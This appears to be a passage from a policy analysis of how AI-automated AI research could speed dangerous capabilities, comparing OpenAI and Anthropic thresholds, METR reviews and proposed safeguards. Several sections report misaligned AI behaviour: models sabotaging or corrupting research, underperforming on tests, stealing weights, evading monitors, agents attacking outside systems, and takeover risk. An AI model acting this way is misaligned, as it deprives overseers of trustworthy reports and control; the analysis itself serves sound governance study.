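The slowness of physical work also protects people, because someone making a biological weapon has to grow cells and repeat failed experiments. But defenders have to protect millions of people after the outbreak has begun, while an attacker needs only one success and may have prepared in secret for months. Preparations that work against many diseases, such as clean indoor air and stocks of good masks, are therefore more valuable when warning is short, because they work before anyone has identified the pathogen.

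Governments could measure how much AI helps the defence by running exercises with a harmless stand-in for an unknown disease and timing each step up to a vaccine ready for distribution. New trials of whether AI helps people with actual laboratory work would help show how much it helps attackers. If that help grows while the time to distribution barely falls, biology would be the field where the fourth premise is most dangerous. At present there is little public evidence that AI's help with laboratory work is growing.

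### Law and public institutions

Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that it already takes years to understand a new technology and decide how to respond. Faster progress could push governments into hasty measures, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI. It could also displace workers faster than they can retrain. Both would weaken the institutions that have to manage the other dangers.

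Alarming events can make institutions move faster. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The danger got the attention of powerful people within weeks, but getting them to agree on a response takes much longer.

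AI could help officials draft rules, read evidence and forecast problems, but it can't shorten a consultation without giving people less time to object. For mass persuasion, the deadline is often an election, so platforms and election authorities have to detect a deceptive campaign and respond before people vote. More generally, how well institutions cope depends on whether they act on early measurements or wait for a disaster.

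### METR's forecasting pilot

In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely a large acceleration was and what it would do to society (METR, August 2025). The panel was eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events in general. Five of the eight experts had research experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in computing or a related field.

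The main question was about effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently methods use it. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

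| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that results on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. However, nearly all of the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changed, which suggests they would learn little from such a result. The experts reacted much more strongly to another hypothetical, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group would learn much from success on day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

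Anthropic's doubled pace may be closer to the forecasters' threefold increase than it looks, because their baselines differ. The baseline in METR's later assessment already includes most of the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Multiplying the two increases (1.9 × 1.9) gives about 3.6 times the older pace. This comparison is crude because index points are not effective compute and one lab is not the whole industry. The faster pace would also have to last two years to meet the forecasters' condition.

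The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four events chosen to represent upheaval or catastrophe, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

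These medians come from 18 people, so they could shift noticeably if one or two changed their minds, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of a thousand or more. METR calls the results only suggestive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless cites the acceleration forecasts, and describes the uncertainty as an extreme planning challenge for policymakers. Energy use is also a poor guide to the dangers discussed here, because a wave of cyberattacks could do enormous damage without doubling the world's electricity consumption.

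The forecasters' reasons are more informative than their percentages. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level general AI had arrived, with vast effects on energy use. Superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. Physical barriers are a good reason for confidence when an attacker has to grow a virus or build something, but a much weaker one in cybersecurity, where the attack is only software and the repair may have to wait for someone to visit the machine.

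## At what point do the labs' own rules treat it as dangerous?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. A week later, OpenAI rated a model it was releasing as having reached one of its own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its models improve, while OpenAI's concerns how much a model helps its researchers. Neither company had promised to stop building more capable models on reaching these thresholds.

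### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical level for each.

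A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. At this level, people can still direct all of the model's work. The threshold is also a fairly early warning, because if such an assistant doubled each researcher's output, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast under the rough formula given earlier for turning productivity into pace (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

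The only safeguard OpenAI lists for self-improvement at the High level is strong security around the model. OpenAI reasons that AI progress may be starting to accelerate by then, so preparations for the Critical level need to be well advanced.

OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, indicated by either a research agent better than human scientists or a sustained speed-up in progress. The speed-up would mean making a generational improvement in models, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards and security.

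OpenAI's reason for the Critical threshold is essentially the amplifier claim. It fears that much faster AI research could bring new capabilities and risks too quickly for its current oversight to identify and manage, including the risk of losing control of the system itself. Before 2025, it grouped self-improvement with a model's ability to act alone or copy itself. It separated them because it considered a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" a distinct danger.

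The promise to halt is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough to end the halt. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when it published the framework. Its rule for cyberattack includes the same promise, and OpenAI released Astra, with restrictions on its cyber skills, two days after confirming that the model was Critical in that field. After a Critical rating for self-improvement, development could likewise continue once OpenAI was satisfied with its own precautions.

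### Anthropic's doubled pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The policy's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests models against this threshold only in AI research, which suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess.

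Anthropic also says that AI research alone could accelerate AI so much that "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". The listed threats are chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned AI, so this statement is the third premise of the amplifier claim. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they are the field where the evidence that general AI gains carry over to dangerous capabilities is strongest.

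Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it met if there were a "dramatic acceleration", for which all of these conditions have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast.
- The pace is double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to its research.
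- Much of the doubling could plausibly come from automation, and not from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with a lab that normally triples both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the lab would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9²). On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year (9⁵), so OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's.

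Anthropic's own plans for this level include research into much stronger security, automated analysis of logs from all critical AI development work, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models wouldn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a state tried to steal them or a malicious insider, up to and including the chief executive, tried to misuse them. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

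Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model at this level, or if all the competitors at this level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither looks likely at present. Mowshowitz reports that Epoch AI's index rates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about equally, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a long lead unless its unreleased models are far ahead of everyone else's.

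### How the thresholds compare

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. These resemble Anthropic's two tests. Google's evidence that Gemini 4 Argon had not caused a significant overall acceleration was the survey of 12 senior managers and specialists described earlier.

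In March 2025, Forethought proposed a stricter rule. Labs should treat AI as very dangerous once it can triple the pace of software progress, and should pause when the pace has doubled unless strong protections are in place. Forethought chose tripling because AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks to achieve it, and because the pace might rise further soon afterwards. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, but of overall progress, and crossing it does not by itself require a pause.

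| Threshold | What the lab measures | Pace required | What the lab has promised or should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help given to researchers | None stated | Apply strong security |
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Degree of automation | None stated | Follow its own safety plans; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Rate of progress | Twice the earlier rate | The same |
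| Forethought's proposed warning sign | Rate of software progress | Twice the 2020–23 rate | Pause unless strong protections are in place |
| OpenAI, Critical | Skill, or rate of progress | Five times the 2024 rate | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards |

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High

On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but decided that GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released alongside it, fell short. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's descriptions of five tests:

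- In Internal Research Debugging, the model reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version does, with the same output.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it gives an already trained model further training to improve it at a particular task, with limited time and computing power.
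- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a competition, and OpenAI ranks that model's predictions against reference solutions.

These are all checkable tasks, and none directly measures how much a model helps a researcher, so someone at OpenAI has to judge how much help a high score implies. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture but are good enough when combined with staff's experience of using the model. A general index would have helped even less. Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, although several other tests showed substantial differences between them.

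OpenAI's other announcements also suggest how much judgement is involved. It announced its automated research intern in early September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had not rated High. The two decisions are compatible, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But a benchmark can't settle whether a system is a very good engineering assistant or just one that can do some tasks lasting days.

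According to the system card, OpenAI worries about two kinds of harm from a model at this level. First, the model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The corrupted work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage. Second, a research agent might obtain passwords or model weights and act without permission.

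OpenAI responded with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour, stronger containment during internal training and testing, and tighter limits on access to the less restricted versions of the model. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after three weeks of trying to defeat it, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI may have fixed them before the release.

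These safeguards address sabotage and escape, but do little about OpenAI's stated reason for the thresholds, which is that dangerous capabilities could arrive faster. A perfectly obedient model would speed up their arrival just as much. The High rating itself probably added few obligations, because GPT-6.2 Astra was already rated Critical for cyberattack and High for biology, and those ratings require at least the same standard of security.

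### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders know more about the dispute over Anthropic's threshold because the company let METR review its reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

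METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR also found that the staff survey's answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount was small, but it favoured Anthropic's case and could matter in a sample that METR already considered too small.

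In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took account of Anthropic's planned corrections but kept its objection about acceleration before full automation. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had already announced the much stronger Mythos Preview by the time the review came out, so this outside check did not cover the company's best model.

Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold, and according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic invited METR to investigate that claim. In November, with much better access than it had in May, METR again judged the risk to be low but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. METR had objected in May that Anthropic's evidence was too thin to be reassuring, but this time the evidence itself gave reason to doubt that Anthropic was below the threshold.

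### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup from AI moved closer to twofold during the autumn. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI but estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. It raised the estimate to 1.7 times in the later Haiku 5.5 card. Anthropic then warned in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Zinner reports.

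METR published its estimate of 1.9 on 5 November. METR's Ajeya Cotra compared it with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish said in the statement printed by ETV Bharat that Anthropic's own analysis would follow within weeks and would include where the company stood against its policy.

Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

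Whether Cotra is right about the present depends partly on what Anthropic means by "the rate we'd expect". If it means the rate past trends predict, METR's 1.9 is too close to 2 to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the line. If it means the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, Anthropic probably hasn't crossed it. METR attributes about 80% of the increase to AI, so without AI the pace would still have risen to about 1.18 times the old one. The current pace is only about 1.6 times that (1.9 / 1.18).

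The policy also requires comparing progress with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and a faster stretch within or before that period would lower the ratio further. But METR's staff would not be surprised if the true acceleration was threefold, which could satisfy every version of the test.

Anthropic didn't have to resolve any of this, because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. By 10 November, Anthropic and Cotra therefore agreed that the company had reached the threshold, but they still disagreed about whether its existing models had already produced the acceleration.

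Anthropic based the decision on future models, so on a literal reading it has met the threshold but may not have a model that triggers another duty in the policy. It must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that it has concluded crosses the threshold, and it says its newest released model doesn't.

As a further precaution, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, so that it could improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, reports that Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. A newly trained model that advances the frontier may not do research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work.

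Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require any of these steps, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. It is hard to estimate how much the steps slow progress. If Anthropic's models improve by 30 points a year on a capabilities index, six weeks of progress is about 3.5 points and 14 days about 1.2. The slowdown could be much smaller than that, since researchers can keep improving existing models and use older ones in their work while they wait.

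### Self-assessment

The labs decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. These people know the models well, but they also have reasons to want them released.

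The labs' decisions increasingly rely on subjective judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by stronger models, so that its safety case would not depend on those assessments alone.

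The models can also affect the evidence used to assess their risks. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems at this level might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of its research skills, OpenAI's framework calls for better testing methods or a cautious estimate of the score the model could have achieved. This precaution matters more now that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

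Outside reviewers can correct some of this, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer. But a reviewer that depends on the lab's permission can publish only part of what it learns, as with METR's redacted assessment. Laws and independent audits could reduce this dependence.

### Late warnings

A threshold based on the pace of progress can't give a warning until the pace has already risen. Under one of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical, progress must stay at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The other criterion, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but only if the agent arrived before the acceleration.

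AI has sped up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, so a test for models that can replace the whole research staff would have missed the acceleration.

Even a doubling takes months to detect. If a lab normally gains 13.6 index points a year, doubling that pace puts it only 1.1 points further above the old trend each month. It would take about five months to get 5.8 points above the trend, which Mythos Preview did in a single jump. Until more models arrive, the lab can't easily tell a lasting doubling from one lucky model generation. METR reported the acceleration about a year after it began.

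Forethought proposes measuring software progress every two months and acting when a lab has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months. The long window guards against flukes but delays detection, so Forethought would shorten it to six months when AI is very likely to be the cause of the speedup. To catch a sudden acceleration, it would also test whether a model can do a set of AI research tasks unaided. For example, a lab might argue that a model that fails more than five of ten such tasks won't speed up its research significantly.

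Anthropic partly avoids the delay by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. It used this provision in November. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast about unreleased models than a measurement of existing ones.

### Rules the labs can rewrite

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. This commitment remained through version 2.2, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research because rapid advances in AI could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI development.

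The February 2026 statement about Opus 4.6 concerned the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The current version has no entry-level threshold and no general commitment to pause unilaterally. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic must have been working on such a large rewrite for some time. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. That is a reason to drop the commitment to pause, but not the entry-level threshold, which served as an early warning. Version 3.4 acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

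Anthropic has reworded the acceleration threshold twice since then. In April it clarified that AI must double the rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity, which is a much higher bar. In July it excluded cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the old pace, the threshold is not met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been.

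This makes sense for estimating warning time, which depends on the actual pace. But a lab in that position would have handed much of its research to AI, which can leave people understanding less of it, and the threshold wouldn't account for that. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

Both changes ruled out looser readings that would have made the threshold easier to meet. But Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the second change, which is decent evidence that it wasn't rewriting the rule to avoid ever reaching it. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic was selling shares at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company's progress is about to double.

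Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its scaling policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

OpenAI has loosened its rules for a similar reason. It once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's promise to delay also lapses once it no longer has a significant lead. In a close race, each company could therefore relax its rules because of what the other has done.

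## What could limit the amplification?

Each lab judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold, and can relax its rules when a rival does. Most proposals for limiting the danger address these weaknesses. Some would let outsiders see how much research a lab has automated, some would change how labs run their research agents, and some would slow the research down. None blocks all five routes by which automated research could lead to dangerous capabilities.

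### Measurements and resident auditors

Better information doesn't block any route to danger, but it gives people more warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measurements, including these six:

| Measurement | What it tracks | How easy it is to collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Easy | Bigger training runs also raise it |
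| Uses of computing power | How much goes to the lab's own agents | Fairly easy | Labs consider it very sensitive |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human review | Fairly easy | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Planted sabotage | The percentage of attempts that monitoring catches | Hard | Agents told to misbehave may act differently from agents that choose to |
| Real sabotage attempts | How often agents try to subvert research | Hard | It misses attempts that nobody detects |
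| Defects in AI-generated work | How well review catches mistakes | Hard | Labs may disagree about what counts as a defect |

The measurements are most useful together. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on computing power, so computing makes up 67% of the total. Spending another $1 billion on computing power for research agents would raise that share to 75%, but so would spending $1 billion more on a training run. A breakdown of how the lab uses its computing power would distinguish the two.

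The sabotage measurements can also be combined. If monitoring catches 40% of planted sabotage and the lab records 12 real attempts in a quarter, the true number may be about 30. This estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, and it would be too low if the agents hid theirs better.

Many of the measurements lag behind events, and they might barely change at the most important moment. If choosing research directions were the last task that needed people, automating it could speed up progress enormously but add little to the measured level of automation. Labs would also collect most of the figures themselves, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that labs might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

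Chan and colleagues, in their September paper on intelligence explosions, want governments to consider having outside experts test AI systems before a lab uses them internally, and placing auditors inside certain companies. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. Senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

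Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made a similar proposal earlier that month. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a permanent team of outside evaluators with "employee-like access", who would examine both a lab's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Permanent access would clearly improve on METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, but evaluators with access aren't necessarily free to publish what they find. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public report, and an embedded evaluator on the same terms could discover a danger without being able to warn anyone. A legal right to inform a regulator in confidence would solve much of this problem without giving trade secrets to competitors. The main remaining drawback is that more people would know the lab's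 secrets and could leak them.

### What the law covers so far

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with frontier models. OpenAI published a document in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. But Chan and colleagues, who cite all three, conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside a lab or don't specify which indicators the lab must report. A lab could therefore obey the law without regulators knowing that its pace of progress had doubled.

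The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in pretraining, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. That helps show how big a model is, but not how much of the research behind it was done by AI.

Amodei proposed principles for new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum and opposes a national law that would broadly override state laws.

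### Four safeguards inside the lab

Clymer and colleagues recommend four minimum safeguards, two of which they say labs should have in place by the time agents automate most internal research. They consider a lab to have reached this point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

Anthropic may already have passed that test, although Claude leads only about a quarter of its research. METR's best guess implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, so giving up AI would slow it by about 41%. If staff account for a third of research effort, losing half of them would cut that effort by only about 21% (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), so Anthropic would pass. If staff account for all of it, the cut would be 50%, and Anthropic would narrowly fail.

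One of these two safeguards is that people continue to thoroughly understand how the lab trains its models, tests them and establishes that they are safe. Staff would inspect training data and experimental code, and would let AI judge the safety evidence only if they had good reason to trust the AI. This would hinder inheritance, in which a misaligned model corrupts its successor. It would also take a lot of staff time, and human review is already a bottleneck.

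Human approval can also become a formality. In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer compares the problem to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges tend to defer to a simple system like this, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI's argument about its successor.

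The other early safeguard is a set of tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission or researching weapons. These tools would help against large secret projects but could miss small ones. In the post-training experiments described earlier, ten hours on a single processor cost about $30, which would be easy to overlook in a frontier lab's budget.

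The remaining two safeguards should be ready before agents can rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. One would require labs to tell their home governments promptly about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. That would give officials more time to respond, though they might need new legal powers to do so. A government could also use the information to pursue a military advantage.

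Labs would also need security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, dishonest employees and AI systems from stealing their most important software. This would hinder the spread of dangerous abilities through stolen models but not through published research. Clymer and colleagues expect this security to take years to build, and say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A lab that started when their paper came out in 2025 would be ready in 2027 at the earliest, but Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for automated research.

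Security also affects whether a lab can slow down. *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano argues that labs should pause progress on algorithms until their model weights and research secrets are secure. If China stole the most advanced system during an intelligence explosion, the labs could no longer slow down, even if their own models were behaving badly.

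### Speed limits

These safeguards slow research only by adding work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, which would directly limit general gains from better training methods.

Suppose a regulator allowed an increase of four points a quarter on a capabilities index. A lab learns a model's score only after training at least part of it, so the lab could exceed the limit by accident. The rule would therefore have to restrict how the lab uses the model. If a new model finished training three months after the last one and scored six points higher, the lab would have to wait another six weeks before using it, including for research. Anthropic's rule that a newly trained frontier model may not work on future models for 14 days is a weaker version of the same idea.

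A limit like this would slow the feedback loop, but it wouldn't stop someone from giving a model one particular dangerous skill, which might hardly change the model's overall score.

Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause specific research work in data centres. A cap on the number of automated researchers would have to be very tight. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. If models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, this would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A 99% cut would still leave the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, while frontier labs employ thousands of people. Limiting the computing power for experiments might work better, because even a very large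 workforce needs to test its ideas.

Such powers would have to exist before an acceleration began. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI fully automated research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They average results from three subfields of AI. The central estimates of the returns to research, r, in these subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the margins of error for two of the three extend below 1, and progress would slow down if r were that low.

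Their calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast (2^1.4), even though researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers made progress only 1.4 times as fast (2^0.5) and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 44 months, which is still a short time to create a regulator, write its rules and train its inspectors.

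Besides their economic cost, these powers carry a political risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow down every company except one it favoured.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

Labs slowed some of their work in 2026 after AI agents reached outside systems during tests. In August, OpenAI tightened model isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But researchers can move to other models, as most did when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, so pausing only one run or model does little to slow a whole lab. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model until January has the same limitation.

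In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Indian Express, he warned that stronger misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He thought that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two, and using the time for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk.

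Amodei's next step after embedded evaluators is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. His last step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

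Other leaders supported the general idea, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk replied only, "Dario is right". OpenAI later supported voluntary industry standards and international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Rivals can agree on this principle much more easily than on a specific limit that would make one of them lose its lead.

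Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano thinks labs should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later.

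The best time to pause depends on whether a lab will still be able to do so later. A six-month pause delays 7.5 index points of progress when models improve by 15 points a year, and 15 points when they improve by 30. A lab that could pause only once would delay more progress by waiting until models improve faster. Christiano's argument is still persuasive, because a later pause achieves nothing if the lab has lost control of its models or someone has stolen them.

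### Conitzer's game

Labs often say that they would stop if their rivals did. Conitzer examines this with a game between two players, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Starting also creates expected damage of r, which both players suffer in full. (This r is unrelated to the returns to research.)

The expected damage from two projects is twice that from one in the table's first three rows, but no greater in the last row.

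| Expected damage | Both start | One starts (starter, other) | Neither starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, adds up | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Both start and both benefit |
| 3/4, adds up | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Both start and both lose |
| 3/2, adds up | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Neither starts |
| 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Both start or neither does |

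When the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so each player gains by starting whenever r is below 1. But when r is above 1/2, both players do better if neither starts than if both do. Between these values the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. A promise to hold back isn't enough here, because a player who believed it would still gain by starting. When r is 3/4, a penalty larger than 1/4 would remove that gain.

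In the last row, the players are uncertain about the same fact, such as whether recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does. Conitzer compares this situation to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well do so too, because if the house is flammable, it will burn down anyway, even though both would prefer that neither lit any.

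Trust matters much more in this version. With r at 3/2, a player is better off starting only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to start. If r were 10, that likelihood would have to exceed 90%. Even without a penalty, embedded evaluators could therefore help by showing each lab that the other was holding back. This game also undermines a common excuse for racing, because a lab that considers the danger enormous can justify starting only if it is almost certain that its rival will.

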